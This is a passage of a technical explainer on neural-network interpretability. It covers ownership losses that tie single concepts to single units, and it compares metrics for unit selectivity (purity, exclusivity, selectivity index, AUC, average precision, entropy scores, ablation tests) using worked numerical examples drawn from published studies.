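# Ownership losses: training a neural network so that each concept has its own unit, and measuring how selective units are

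## What does it mean for one unit to own a concept?

An ownership loss is a term that researchers add to a neural network's training objective so that only one unit represents a particular token (a word or piece of a word) or concept. A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Training adjusts the weights in those layers to lower the loss, a score of the network's errors. In a language model, the ordinary loss measures how badly the network predicts the next token. An ownership loss adds a preference for which number inside the network represents what, which the ordinary loss lacks. The name is uncommon, and most of the relevant research is described as concept anchoring, selectivity regularisation, monosemanticity losses or decorrelation. This research is part of interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs.

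### One small layer

Researchers mostly look for such units in the feed-forward layers of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) breaks a feed-forward layer into independent units, each with a row of reading weights and a column of writing weights. A unit multiplies the incoming vector by its reading weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through an activation function to get a single number, its activation. It then multiplies its writing column by this activation and adds the result to the layer's output.

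Suppose the token "the" reaches the layer as the vector (2, 1) and a unit has the reading weights (3, −1). The weighted sum is 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5. ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero and keeps positive ones, so the activation is 5. If "Paris" arrives as (1, 4), the sum is −1 and the activation is zero. So this unit is active on "the" but not on "Paris". Oskin's baseline model has twelve layers with 3,072 such units in each, and every unit takes a vector of 768 numbers as input.

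A unit is one coordinate of a layer's activation vector, which many papers call a "neuron". A concept is a property of the input that a person can label as present or absent. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) gives words ending in "ed", gerunds and names of cities as examples. The simplest case is "this token is 'the'".

It makes sense to ask what a single coordinate represents only if something in the architecture distinguishes it from other directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out that one could rotate all the word vectors at a network's input and undo the rotation in the next set of weights. The coordinates would be entirely different, but the network would compute the same outputs. An activation function breaks this symmetry because it acts on each coordinate separately, creating what they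 call a privileged basis. This makes concepts more likely to line up with units but doesn't guarantee that they will.

### Local and distributed codes

In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) call a representation local when the network uses one unit for each entity. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many entities. A layer in which every concept has an owner is a local representation of those concepts.

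They use most of their chapter to argue for distributed representations, on the grounds of efficiency and generalisation. If each unit covers one cell of a six-dimensional space, a million units can distinguish only ten steps along each dimension, because accuracy grows with the sixth root of the number of units. If the units have large, overlapping zones, accuracy grows in proportion to their number, provided that few points occur at once and neighbouring points call for similar effects. Distributed representations also help a network generalise. When it learns that chimpanzees like onions, it raises its estimate that gorillas do too, if gorillas have a similar pattern. With one unit per animal, changing the chimpanzee unit's connections doesn't affect the gorilla unit, so the network needs an extra mechanism to generalise.

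In return, the local code offers what Hinton and colleagues call a "handle", a single unit that can be given a name, so that the builder of the network knows what the parts stand for. It is still true, as they also warn, that labelled units can give a false sense of understanding if the network's behaviour depends on a whole pattern of interacting influences.

Whether a code counts as local depends on the list of concepts. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, works through an example borrowed from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, a set of objects in four colours and four shapes. A network could use sixteen units, one per coloured shape. It could use eight, one per colour and one per shape. Or it could give each of the sixteen objects its own on-off pattern over four units, in which case no unit has a meaning of its own. The eight-unit code is local if the concepts are colours and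 shapes, but not if they are coloured shapes, because a green square activates two units. Olah calls this kind of code composition and regards it as very favourable for interpretability.

### The response matrix

To say how close a layer comes to ownership, one can tabulate its responses. The response matrix has a row for each unit and a column for each concept. Its entry a(u,c) is the mean non-negative activation of unit u over occurrences of concept c; where an activation function lets small negative values through, they count as zero. Because the entry is a mean per occurrence, a common token gets no larger a number merely for being common. Here is an invented layer with three units:

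| | "the" | number words | city names | row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Unit 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Unit 3 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| column total | 8 | 5 | 9 | |

Purity is the share of unit u's total activation that comes from concept c, which is a(u,c) divided by the row total. Exclusivity is the share of concept c's total activation that occurs in unit u, which is a(u,c) divided by the column total.

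Unit 1 responds only to "the", so its purity is 100 percent. But it carries only 2 of the 8 points of activation that "the" produces, an exclusivity of 25 percent. Someone watching only unit 1 would never mistake another concept for "the", but would miss most of the layer's response to it. Unit 2 has the opposite problem with number words. It carries 4 of the 5 points they produce, an exclusivity of 80 percent, but they supply only 40 percent of its activation, which is its purity. For city names, unit 3 has a purity of 90 percent and an exclusivity of 100 percent.

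A unit owns a concept when both shares for that pair reach a chosen threshold. If the threshold is 80 percent for each share, unit 3 owns city names and the other two concepts have no owner. Coverage, the fraction of concepts that have an owner, is then one third.

If the threshold for ownership is above 50 percent, a unit can own at most one concept and a concept can have at most one owner, so a layer never has more owned concepts than units. Oskin's baseline copies the architecture of the small version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. That version has a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens but only 36,864 units across all twelve feed-forward layers, so it would have too few units even if the only concepts were single tokens.

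The published work closest to this table comes from research on disentanglement, which looks for representations that separate the independent factors behind the data, such as an object's shape and its colour. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) scores the rows of a similar matrix for "disentanglement" and its columns for "completeness". It reports the two scores separately because they capture different things. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) also calls them "modularity" and "compactness". When both scores are perfect and there are as many coordinates as factors, each row and each column has a single non-zero entry. However, the entries in *DCI-ES* are importances taken from a second model that predicts the factors from the representation, and these can differ from mean activations. If two units fire identically on "the", the predictor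 may use only one of them, which would make the column for "the" look exclusive to that unit even though both respond to the word.

Mean activations also have weaknesses. Purity only accounts for the concepts included in the table, so unit 1 might also respond to Korean text without the table showing it. Exclusivity depends on scale. If we multiply unit 1's reading weights by 12 and divide its writing weights by 12, a ReLU layer computes the same output as before, but unit 1 now has an activation of 24 on "the" and an exclusivity of 24 out of 30, or 80 percent, which is enough to count as ownership. Comparing units within a column therefore requires a common scale, such as each activation multiplied by the length of the unit's vector of writing weights.

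### Superposition and polysemantic units

A network can get around a shortage of units through superposition, but this works against ownership. In superposition, the network stores more concepts than it has units, as overlapping directions in activation space. Two units allow only two directions at right angles, but Elhage and colleagues illustrate how five concepts can share a plane as the spokes of a pentagon, 72 degrees apart. When one concept is present, the reading along either neighbouring direction is about 0.31 of full strength, and the readings along the other two are negative. ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small negative offset removes the 0.31. The scheme fails when several concepts occur together and their interference adds up, so it suits concepts that are seldom present. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly names rare features as the natural candidates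 for superposition and suggests that frequent ones may need cleaner directions. Larger spaces have far more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units.

In a single unit, superposition appears as polysemanticity, meaning that the unit responds to several unrelated concepts. A monosemantic unit responds to only one. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

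But polysemantic units can arise without superposition, and Bricken and colleagues show why with a small calculation. Their model has one on-off unit and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, A, B, C and D, each of which determines the next token.

- If the unit fires on A alone, the model is certain a quarter of the time and has to guess among three tokens otherwise. Its average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82.
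- If the unit fires on A and on B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, about 0.69.

The polysemantic unit has the lower loss. Bricken and colleagues conclude that language models, which train on this kind of loss, will generally represent more features ambiguously rather than fewer features cleanly. This is a serious argument against expecting sparse activity alone to produce clean units. It has less force against a loss that rewards clean units directly, although in the toy case that reward would have to exceed the 0.13 difference in loss.

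Unit 2 in the table is hard to interpret and edit because it responds to both "the" and number words. An activation of 5 is midway between its means for the two, so an observer cannot tell from the activation alone which is present. Ablation sets a unit's activation to zero or to its mean to see what the network loses. Setting unit 2 to zero would remove 80 percent of the layer's response to number words, but also 75 percent of its response to "the". Concepts spread over many units are also hard to edit. Oskin (2026) explains in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* that a person has to alter every copy of such a concept, which disturbs every later unit that takes input from those copies.

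### What an owner would be good for

Ownership is meant to let a person tell whether a concept is active by reading one activation, and change or remove the concept in one place. It would also avoid the need to fit a second model to interpret the first. Oskin works from a transformer's own weights in *Through the Looking Glass* for this reason, because anyone who relies on a second model has to understand that model before they can understand the transformer.

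High purity and exclusivity would not guarantee all of this. Oskin counts a component as legible only if one can say both what activates it and what it produces, and the response matrix covers only what activates it. A unit could respond only to city names and still have an obscure effect on the prediction. A transformer also adds each layer's output to that layer's input, so information about the current token can reach later layers without going through this one. Ablating the owner removes the concept from one layer's response, but later layers may still recover it from the rest of their input.

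### Finding concepts afterwards or building them in

Most interpretability research takes a finished network and looks for concepts in it. One tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict a labelled concept from a layer's activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. Olah notes that a probe would easily find "red" in the sixteen-unit code for coloured shapes, although no unit stands for red. The probe's settings also affect how local a concept looks. Sajjad and colleagues explain that an L1 penalty on a probe's weights pushes it to pick out a few specialised units, while an L2 penalty encourages it to spread the weight over a group.

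A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that someone trains to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a large set. In the version of Bricken and colleagues the activation vector x becomes

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a direction in activation space, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i, which a ReLU layer computes from x. Training minimises the squared error of this reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths, and the penalty keeps most of them at zero. For a layer of 512 units Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features. Since a feature can lie along any direction, the method can separate concepts that share units, and the squared error avoids the incentive of the four-feature example.

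The objection to such tools is that they describe the network from outside. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points to reconstruction error, since the autoencoder only approximates the activations. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) adds that the features have no structural relationship to the path by which the model makes its predictions, because the autoencoder learned them after the model was frozen. Bricken and colleagues don't take a position on whether networks are really composed of features or features are just a convenient description, though they take the recurrence of similar features in different models as a sign that features are more than that.

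An ownership loss takes the other approach, which builds the concept into a known unit during training. The network then uses that unit's activation in its own computation. The designer has to choose which concepts get a unit before or during training, or leave that choice to the loss. The network also loses some of the sharing between concepts that Hinton and colleagues credited with helping networks generalise.

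## How is the selectivity of a unit measured?

Calculating purity and exclusivity requires a full response matrix, covering every unit in the layer and every concept on the list. Most published measures need only one unit and one concept, and give a single number for how closely the two correspond. These measures treat errors differently, so a unit can score nearly perfectly on one and be mediocre on another.

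In a hypothetical text of 10,000 tokens, a concept is present at 100. A unit outputs 1 at 90 of those 100 tokens and at 90 of the other 9,900, and it outputs 0 everywhere else.

### Comparing mean activations

The simplest measure is a difference of means:

D = m₁ − m₀

Here m₁ is the unit's mean activation on tokens where the concept is present, and m₀ is its mean on all other tokens. For the invented unit, m₁ is 0.90 and m₀ is 90/9,900, about 0.009, so D is 0.89. In 2019, Na and colleagues used a difference of this kind to find units for words and phrases in networks that read text. By Sajjad and colleagues' account, Na's group parsed the sentences that activated a unit most strongly, took words and phrases from the parse trees as candidate concepts, and made up sentences to highlight each candidate. If the unit responded strongly to those sentences, they counted it as having learned the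 concept. Sajjad and colleagues warn that the made-up sentences are often ungrammatical, so the unit may be responding to something like repetition rather than the concept.

D depends on the unit's scale, since doubling every activation doubles D. Dividing D by the unit's range (its largest activation minus its smallest) removes this dependence, but then a single extreme activation can shrink the normalized score.

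The class selectivity index, which Morcos and colleagues adapted from neuroscience in 2018, divides by the sum of the means instead:

SI = (m_max − m_rest) / (m_max + m_rest)

The term m_max is the unit's mean activation on the class it responds to most, and m_rest is the average of its means on all the other classes. If activations are never negative, the index runs from 0 to 1. The invented unit's index is (0.900 − 0.009) / (0.900 + 0.009) = 0.98.

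The index doesn't depend on scale, but it does depend on the unit's resting level. A unit that always outputs 10 when the concept is absent and 11 when it is present distinguishes the two cases perfectly, yet its index is only 1/21, about 0.05. Negative activations make the formula meaningless. For example, means of 1 and −0.5 give an index of 3.

A less obvious weakness is that the index compares the favourite class with the average of the others, whereas purity compares it with their sum. Suppose the other 9,900 tokens belong to 99 further concepts with 100 tokens each. The unit's means on those concepts add up to 0.90, however the 90 false alarms are distributed among them. Its purity is therefore 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.90), or 50 percent. The average of the 99 means is still only 0.009, so the index is still 0.98, within 0.02 of perfect, even though half the unit's activation is on other concepts.

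### Treating the unit as a detector

One can also treat the unit as a detector and count its mistakes. Recall is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the unit fires, here 90 of 100, or 0.90. Precision is the share of the unit's firings that occur when the concept is present, here 90 of 180, or 0.50. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.64.

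Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, describe selectivity in terms of sets. They treat a concept as a set of inputs, and the inputs that activate a unit as another set. A unit "detects" a concept if it fires on every input in the concept's set, and "separates" it if it also stays silent on all other inputs. They point out that searching from concept to unit can give a different answer from searching from unit to concept. In their illustration, three units fire on all tigers, but one of them also fires on cars. A search that starts from tigers will find that unit, but a search that starts from the unit will find both tigers and cars.

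Zhang and colleagues define the error of a separation as the share of inputs on which the unit and the concept disagree. This measure is nearly useless for a rare concept. Suppose a concept occurs in 100 of 10,000 tokens. A unit that misses 10 of those tokens and fires wrongly on 90 others has an error of 1 percent, the same as a unit that never fires. In their experiments they use F1, which gives the unit that never fires a score of zero.

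Recall and precision require a threshold above which the unit counts as firing. For units with graded activations, two other measures need no threshold because they use only the ranking of tokens by activation.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen token with the concept has a higher activation than a randomly chosen token without it, counting ties as half. For the invented unit, the token with the concept has the higher activation with probability 0.892 and the two tie with probability 0.107, so the AUC is about 0.95.

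Average precision lowers the threshold step by step and adds up the precision at each step, weighted by how much recall that step gains:

AP = Σₙ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) Pₙ

For the invented unit, recall rises in only two steps. With the threshold just below 1, recall rises from 0 to 0.90 at a precision of 0.50. With the threshold at 0, every token counts as a detection, so recall gains the last 0.10 at a precision of 0.01. Multiplying each gain in recall by its precision and adding the results gives 0.45.

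Suau and colleagues scored units this way in 2020. In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) use the same approach to look for units that respond to the Big Five, a standard division of personality into five traits. They rank 60 questionnaire statements by a unit's value at the last token. A unit scores well for extraversion if the extraversion statements rank highest.

AUC and average precision depend only on how a unit's activations are ranked, so the unit that rests at 10 and rises to 11 gets a perfect score on both. A unit that rises from 10 to 10.001 would also get a perfect score, although later layers could make little use of such a small difference.

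### Why the scores disagree

For a unit that outputs only 0 or 1, most of these measures depend on two rates. One is the recall r, and the other is the false-alarm rate f, the share of tokens without the concept on which the unit fires. Then D is r − f, the selectivity index is (r − f) / (r + f), and the AUC is (1 + r − f) / 2. None of the three formulas contains the frequency of the concept. Precision does depend on it. If the concept makes up a share π of all tokens, then

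precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The invented unit has a false-alarm rate of only 0.9 percent, but tokens without the concept are 99 times as common as tokens with it, so the unit produces as many false alarms as correct firings. If the concept appeared at half of all tokens and the two rates stayed the same, precision would be 0.99. If it appeared at only 10 tokens in 10,000, precision would be 0.09. The selectivity index would be 0.98 in all three cases.

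| Measure | Invented unit | Same rates, concept at half of all tokens | Unit that fires once, on the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Selectivity index | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| AUC | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.505 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Average precision | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.02 |

The last column shows the opposite failure. The unit fires at only one token in 10,000, and the concept occurs at that token. Its selectivity index and precision are therefore perfect, although it misses 99% of the concept's occurrences.

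The best measure depends on the purpose. If someone uses the invented unit to detect the concept, half of its firings will be false positives, so its precision of 0.50 matters more than its index of 0.98. AUC is more useful for comparing the same unit on two texts in which the concept appears at different frequencies.

Purity has the same weakness as the index if the table is coarse. The invented unit has a purity of 99 percent if the table has only two columns, one for the concept and one for everything else, but 50 percent if each of the 99 other concepts has its own column. Any report of purity therefore has to list the concepts used to calculate it.

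### Scores that need no target concept

Some measures describe how concentrated a unit's responses are without naming a concept in advance. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, use token entropy. They turn a unit's activation on each vocabulary token into a share p(d) of its total activation and compute

H = −Σ p(d) log p(d)

The entropy H is zero if all the activation comes from one token, and it reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the vocabulary size, if every token contributes equally. With natural logarithms, e to the power H is the number of tokens that would give the same entropy if the unit responded equally to them and to no others. In the sparse layers of the models that Takahashi and colleagues trained, H is between 6 and 7, or roughly 400 to 1,100 tokens. The activation is more concentrated than in their baseline but still far from one unit per token.

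Token entropy also depends on how often each token occurs. Takahashi and colleagues describe the quantity behind p(d) as a mean response, but their formula divides the summed activation by the size of the whole corpus rather than by the number of times token d occurs, so common tokens get larger shares. Suppose a unit outputs 1 on every "the" and every "Paris", and a text contains "the" 900 times and "Paris" 9 times. The formula gives shares of 0.99 and 0.01 and an entropy of 0.06, close to the 0 of a unit that responds to only one token. If the activation were averaged over each token's occurrences, as in the response matrix, the shares would be equal and the entropy would be 0.69.

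Takahashi and colleagues' second measure, semantic entropy, is meant to recognise a unit that responds to many words with related meanings. It takes the tokens that activate the unit strongly and computes the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each pair (embeddings are the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input). It then sorts the similarities into bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram. Pairs of frequent tokens get more weight. Takahashi and colleagues read a low value as a sign that the tokens form a coherent group. But the entropy measures only how spread out the similarities are, not how high they are. Fifty unrelated words whose similarities all lie near 0.1 would also produce a low value, because the similarities would fall into one bin.

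Researchers often look for language-specific units by measuring each unit's firing rate, which is how often it is positive, in each language. They then turn these rates into shares and take the entropy. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) shows that this method misses a unit that is positive on every token but much higher in English than in other languages. Such a unit has the same firing rate in every language, so its entropy is at the maximum. The paper proposes comparing the whole distribution of activations in each language, including negative values.

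For images there is MonoScore, which Pach and colleagues introduced in 2025. It relies on a separate image encoder, a network that turns each image into a vector so that similar images get similar vectors. Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MonoLoss*, write it as

MonoScore = Σ ãₙ ãₘ sₙₘ / Σ ãₙ ãₘ

Both sums run over all pairs of images n and m. The factor ã is the unit's activation, rescaled so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, and s is the cosine similarity of the two images' vectors. The score is thus the average similarity of image pairs, weighted by how strongly both images activate the unit. Comparing all pairs is slow for large collections, but Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues found that three running sums give exactly the same score. This cut the time for 65,536 images from about 25 minutes to 1.2 seconds and made it practical to use the score as a training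 loss.

Suppose the invented unit is run on a set of 10,000 images, where any two images of the concept have a similarity of 0.8 and all other pairs have 0.2. The unit fires on 180 images, 90 of which show the concept. These 180 images form 16,110 pairs, and in 4,005 of them both images show the concept, so the MonoScore is 0.35. Recall hardly affects the score, since a unit that fired on just 9 images of the concept and 9 others would get 0.34. The score also depends on how the encoder measures similarity. If the encoder places wolves and huskies close together, a unit that responds to both will appear to respond to a single concept.

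### The crisp-and-varying test

Oskin's papers on legible transformers use a test for units whose activation function keeps their values between 0 and 1. A unit counts as selective if, on held-out text, more than half of its values lie within 0.1 of 0 or 1, which makes it "crisp", and the variance of its values is at least 0.003. The variance condition excludes units that output nearly the same number whatever the input.

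The invented unit passes, with every value at 0 or 1 and a variance of about 0.018. A unit that fired on a random 1 percent of tokens would also pass, because the test doesn't involve any concept. In *Legible-by-Construction*, Oskin (2026) applies the test to the value channels of attention heads, which are the counterparts of units in the layers that move information between tokens. About half of the passing channels he sampled had a clear interpretation, such as words for groups of people. One of the others responded most to "regardless", "going", "the" and "not".

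The variance condition also excludes good detectors of rare tokens. A unit that outputs 1 on a share p of tokens and 0 elsewhere has a variance of p(1 − p), which is below 0.003 if p is less than about 0.3 percent. A perfect detector for a token that makes up 0.1 percent of the text would therefore count as constant, although Oskin notes that a unit active on 1 percent of tokens passes easily. At most 332 tokens can each be frequent enough to pass, so in a vocabulary of 50,000 the test would reject a perfect owner for nearly every token.

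The count is also unstable, as Oskin himself notes. In his models a typical unit's variance is only slightly above the threshold, so a small change in variance moves many units across it. The share of passing units can change by tens of percentage points between two saved versions of a model while crispness barely changes. He therefore reports the count only at the end of training, together with the average share of values near 0 or 1.

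### Identical copies

Every score so far describes one unit at a time, so the scores would not change if three identical copies of the invented unit were added to its layer. All four units would have a selectivity index of 0.98, an AUC of 0.95 and an average precision of 0.45. But if the original had been the only unit that responded to the concept, its exclusivity would fall from 100 percent to 25 percent.

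This matters for training as well as measurement. A layer full of copies of one good unit would have an excellent average on any single-unit score but almost no coverage.

Some researchers check whether different concepts share units, but this doesn't detect copies either. Harada and Hamada take the top 10 percent of units for each personality trait and compute the Jaccard coefficient of each pair of sets, which is the number of shared units divided by the number of units in either set. Two random sets of that size would have a coefficient of about 0.05, and the observed coefficients are far lower. So the traits mostly have separate units, but each trait has many. The low overlap is partly a result of the method, because each statement belongs to only one trait, so a unit that ranks the extraversion statements first has to rank the others lower.

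### Causal selectivity

All these scores are based on correlations between activations and concepts, so they don't show whether the network uses the unit. Causal selectivity measures how much ablating a unit, or a set of units, damages the target concept compared with other concepts. There are two common ways to make this comparison.

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measure how far accuracy falls on the target concept and subtract the average fall on the other concepts. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* instead divides the increase in prediction loss on the target languages by the average increase on the other languages.

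The difference between the damage on the target and the damage elsewhere can rank units in the opposite order from their ratio. Suppose that ablating one unit lowers performance by 10 percentage points on the target and 1 point elsewhere, while ablating another lowers it by 50 points and 30 points. The second unit has the larger difference (20 against 9), but the first has the larger ratio (10 against 1.7). The ratio also becomes erratic when there is almost no damage elsewhere. A unit whose removal lowers performance by 0.2 points on the target and 0.01 elsewhere has a ratio of 20, although removing it does practically nothing. Reporting the two damages separately is safer.

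The size of the damage matters when a unit has copies. Ablating one of four identical units removes only a quarter of what they add to the layer's output. The damage to the target concept and the damage to other concepts may shrink together and leave their ratio unchanged, so only the small absolute effect suggests that something else also carries the concept. Searching for the other carriers takes a lot of computation because, as Sajjad and colleagues explain, finding a group of units by ablation would require testing every combination. The 36,864 feed-forward units of a small GPT-2 form about 680 million pairs, before counting larger groups.

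The result also depends on the value that replaces the activation. Setting the unit that rests at 10 to zero changes the layer's output on every token, including those without the concept, so zeroing even a perfect detector could appear to cause damage everywhere. The language study replaces each activation with its mean over the other languages, which keeps the unit within its usual range.

Ablation tests whether the network needs the unit, but not whether the unit alone can produce the concept. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) held the most concept-selective units at a fixed value and found that this degraded the generated text without making the concept appear in it.

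### What distorts the scores

Besides concept frequency, overlap between concepts is a source of error, because it limits the scores that even a perfect detector can reach. For example, a response matrix might have columns for city names and capitalised words, where a fifth of the capitalised words are city names. A unit that fires on every city name and nothing else has a mean of 1 in the first column and 0.2 in the second, so its purity is 83 percent. If another unit detects capitalised words perfectly, both units fire on every city name, and neither can have an exclusivity above 50 percent for city names. City names would then have no owner, even though one unit detects them perfectly. Researchers can avoid this problem by using concepts that never occur together, such as single tokens, or account for it by calculating and reporting the scores that perfect detectors would get.

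The language study found a real case of this in Llama 3.1 8B, where ablating the units that seemed specific to Chinese did little harm to the model's Chinese. About 93 percent of the units that the method associated with Chinese were shared with another language, most often Japanese, and ablating the group shared by Chinese and Japanese harmed both languages. A list that treated each language separately would have suggested that the model has hardly any units for Chinese.

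Overlap can also make a unit's concept seem more abstract than it is. Wu and colleagues looked for units tuned to the size of numbers. Such a unit might respond to the quantity seventeen or just to the digits "17", so they compared its responses to digits with its responses to spelled-out words. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, these responses had a correlation of 0.59 to 0.70 in units that peak at a particular number. This is weaker evidence of an abstract concept than it would be on its own, because randomly chosen units in the same models had correlations of 0.30 to 0.51.

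Many scores need a chance level of this kind. A random unit has an average precision roughly equal to the concept's frequency. In the 10,000-token example that is 0.01, so a score of 0.45 is 45 times chance. For five equally common personality traits it is about 0.2, so the same score is little more than twice chance. MonoScore also needs a chance level, because a unit with random activations gets the average similarity of the image collection rather than zero.

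Choosing units and scoring them on the same data inflates the result further. Wu and colleagues measured selectivity as d′, the difference between a unit's mean activations with and without the concept, in standard deviations. In one representative model, the best single units had a d′ of about 6 on the data used to find them and about 2 on new data. For several concepts, the score on new data was below the chance level, which was set using made-up concepts.

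If 36,864 units had nothing to do with a concept and their scores varied only through normally distributed noise, the highest score would still be about four standard errors above zero. With ten examples of the concept and many examples of everything else, that corresponds to a d′ of about 1.3. The 60 statements in Harada and Hamada's questionnaire are likewise a small sample for searching a model with several hundred thousand units, because some units will score well above 0.2 by luck alone.

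Judging a unit by its strongest activations is another form of selection. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues show the images that activate one feature of an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The images that activate it most strongly all relate to polar bears and ice, but those that activate it more weakly include sports and food. Someone who looked only at the top few images would overestimate the feature's selectivity.

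A model can look more readable because it has failed to train properly. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin's readability score measures how well a unit's weights predict which inputs activate it most. He trained the same baseline eight times, changing only the random starting weights and the data order, and three of the runs did not converge.

| Eight runs of one model | Five converged runs | Three failed runs |
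|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 19.0 to 19.7 | 21.6 to 39.5 |
| Accuracy on LAMBADA, a last-word prediction test | 0.248 to 0.274 | 0.152 to 0.214 |
| Readability score | 33.6 to 38.4 | 40.7 to 49.2 |
| Variety of early-layer representations | 98 to 107 | 30 to 46 |

Every failed run had a higher readability score than every converged run, and the run with the worst perplexity had the highest score. A possible reason is that the failed runs represent inputs in far fewer effective dimensions (last row), so there is less for a unit's weights to distinguish. Oskin decided which runs to exclude on prediction quality alone, before computing any readability score. The same precaution is needed with an ownership loss, because it could raise selectivity by making the network represent less.

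### Comparing sparse autoencoders with their base models

Fereidouni and colleagues tested whether the features of a sparse autoencoder are more selective than the language model's own units. They used two models, Gemma-2-2B and a version of DeepSeek-R1, with existing autoencoders for each, and five labelled datasets covering word classes, named entities, news topics, emotions and encyclopedia categories.

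They first measured how many units the concepts share. For each concept they took the 80 units with the highest mean activation, then divided the number of units that appeared in every concept's set by the number that appeared in at least one. For word classes this share was about 38 percent in the base model and about 18 percent in an autoencoder with 16,000 features. However, a unit that is always strongly active counts as shared even if its activation differs clearly between concepts.

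Their main measure therefore uses the whole distribution of activations. For k concepts, let fᵢ be the distribution of a unit's activations on concept i, and let M be the average of these distributions. With H as the entropy, the unit's separability is

S = √( [H(M) − (1/k) Σ H(fᵢ)] / log₂ k )

This is a normalised Jensen–Shannon distance. It is 0 if the unit's distribution is the same for every concept and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. A layer's score is the average over its units. S is 0.85 for the invented unit, with "concept" and "everything else" as the two classes. Each class has equal weight in the formula, so S doesn't depend on how rare the concept is.

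Gemma-2-2B had these scores:

| Dataset | Base model | Autoencoder, 16,000 features | Autoencoder, 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word classes | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Named entities | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

The autoencoders score higher on every dataset, and the larger one scores higher than the smaller. But separability is a weaker property than ownership. A unit that outputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four news topics has a perfect separability score of 1, because its value identifies the topic exactly. Yet it responds to all four topics, and its purity for the one it responds to most strongly is only 40 percent. Fereidouni and colleagues accept this because they think a unit with clearly distinct distributions may still count as monosemantic.

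The comparison favours the autoencoders in two ways. First, the measure gives a score of 1 to any unit whose activations all come from one concept, so a feature that is active on only a few inputs can score 1 even if it misses most of the concept. A large, sparse set of features has more chances to contain such features than a dense layer. Second, the base-model units here are coordinates of the hidden state, the running sum to which each layer adds its output, not units of a feed-forward layer. The hidden state has no activation function to give it a privileged basis.

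The ablation results are more informative about ownership. Fereidouni and colleagues tried to remove one concept at a time and compared the damage to the target with the damage to the other concepts. Some of their methods only weaken activations, including the one they propose, which multiplies each activation by one minus the probability that a value of that size came from the target concept. With this method, the autoencoder allowed more precise removal than the base model in 38 of 40 comparisons, and with another partial method it did so in all 40. But when they set the relevant units to zero, the autoencoder did better in only 19 of 40. Higher separability helped when adjusting activations based on each unit's full distribution, but it gave no clear advantage for removing whole units, which is what an owner is supposed to make possible.

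### The numbers that would establish ownership

The smallest set of measurements that adequately describes a unit's selectivity is purity, exclusivity, coverage and a causal test. Purity and exclusivity must be measured on text that was not used to choose the unit. Purity must be reported with the list of concepts used to compute it, and exclusivity requires activations on a common scale.

Measuring coverage helps prevent a few highly selective units from being taken as representative of the whole layer. Reports of coverage should include the frequencies of the covered concepts, because a layer that has owners for only the most common tokens may cover little of the vocabulary but much of the text.

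The causal test is to ablate a concept's owner and compare the damage to that concept and to the others with the damage from ablating a random unit of similar activity. The network's ordinary loss also has to be comparable to that of a model trained without the ownership loss, so that a collapsed model isn't mistaken for an interpretable one.

The invented unit has an exclusivity of 100 percent but a purity of only 50 percent if there are 99 other concepts on the list and no copies in the layer. So it would not own its concept at a threshold of 80 percent, despite its selectivity index of 0.98.

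## Do ordinarily trained networks have units for single concepts?

Networks trained without an ownership loss develop some units that respond almost only to one concept. In language models, the clearest cases are units that detect a particular word. It is much harder to show that no other unit also represents that concept, and researchers have mostly studied this indirectly, by removing or changing units and measuring the effect.

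### From grandmother cells to sparse probes

Neuroscientists first asked this question about brains. In the late 1960s Jerome Lettvin popularised the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that fires only when a person sees or thinks of their grandmother. Critics objected that a brain would need too many such cells, and that a person would no longer be able to recognise or remember their grandmother if that one cell died.

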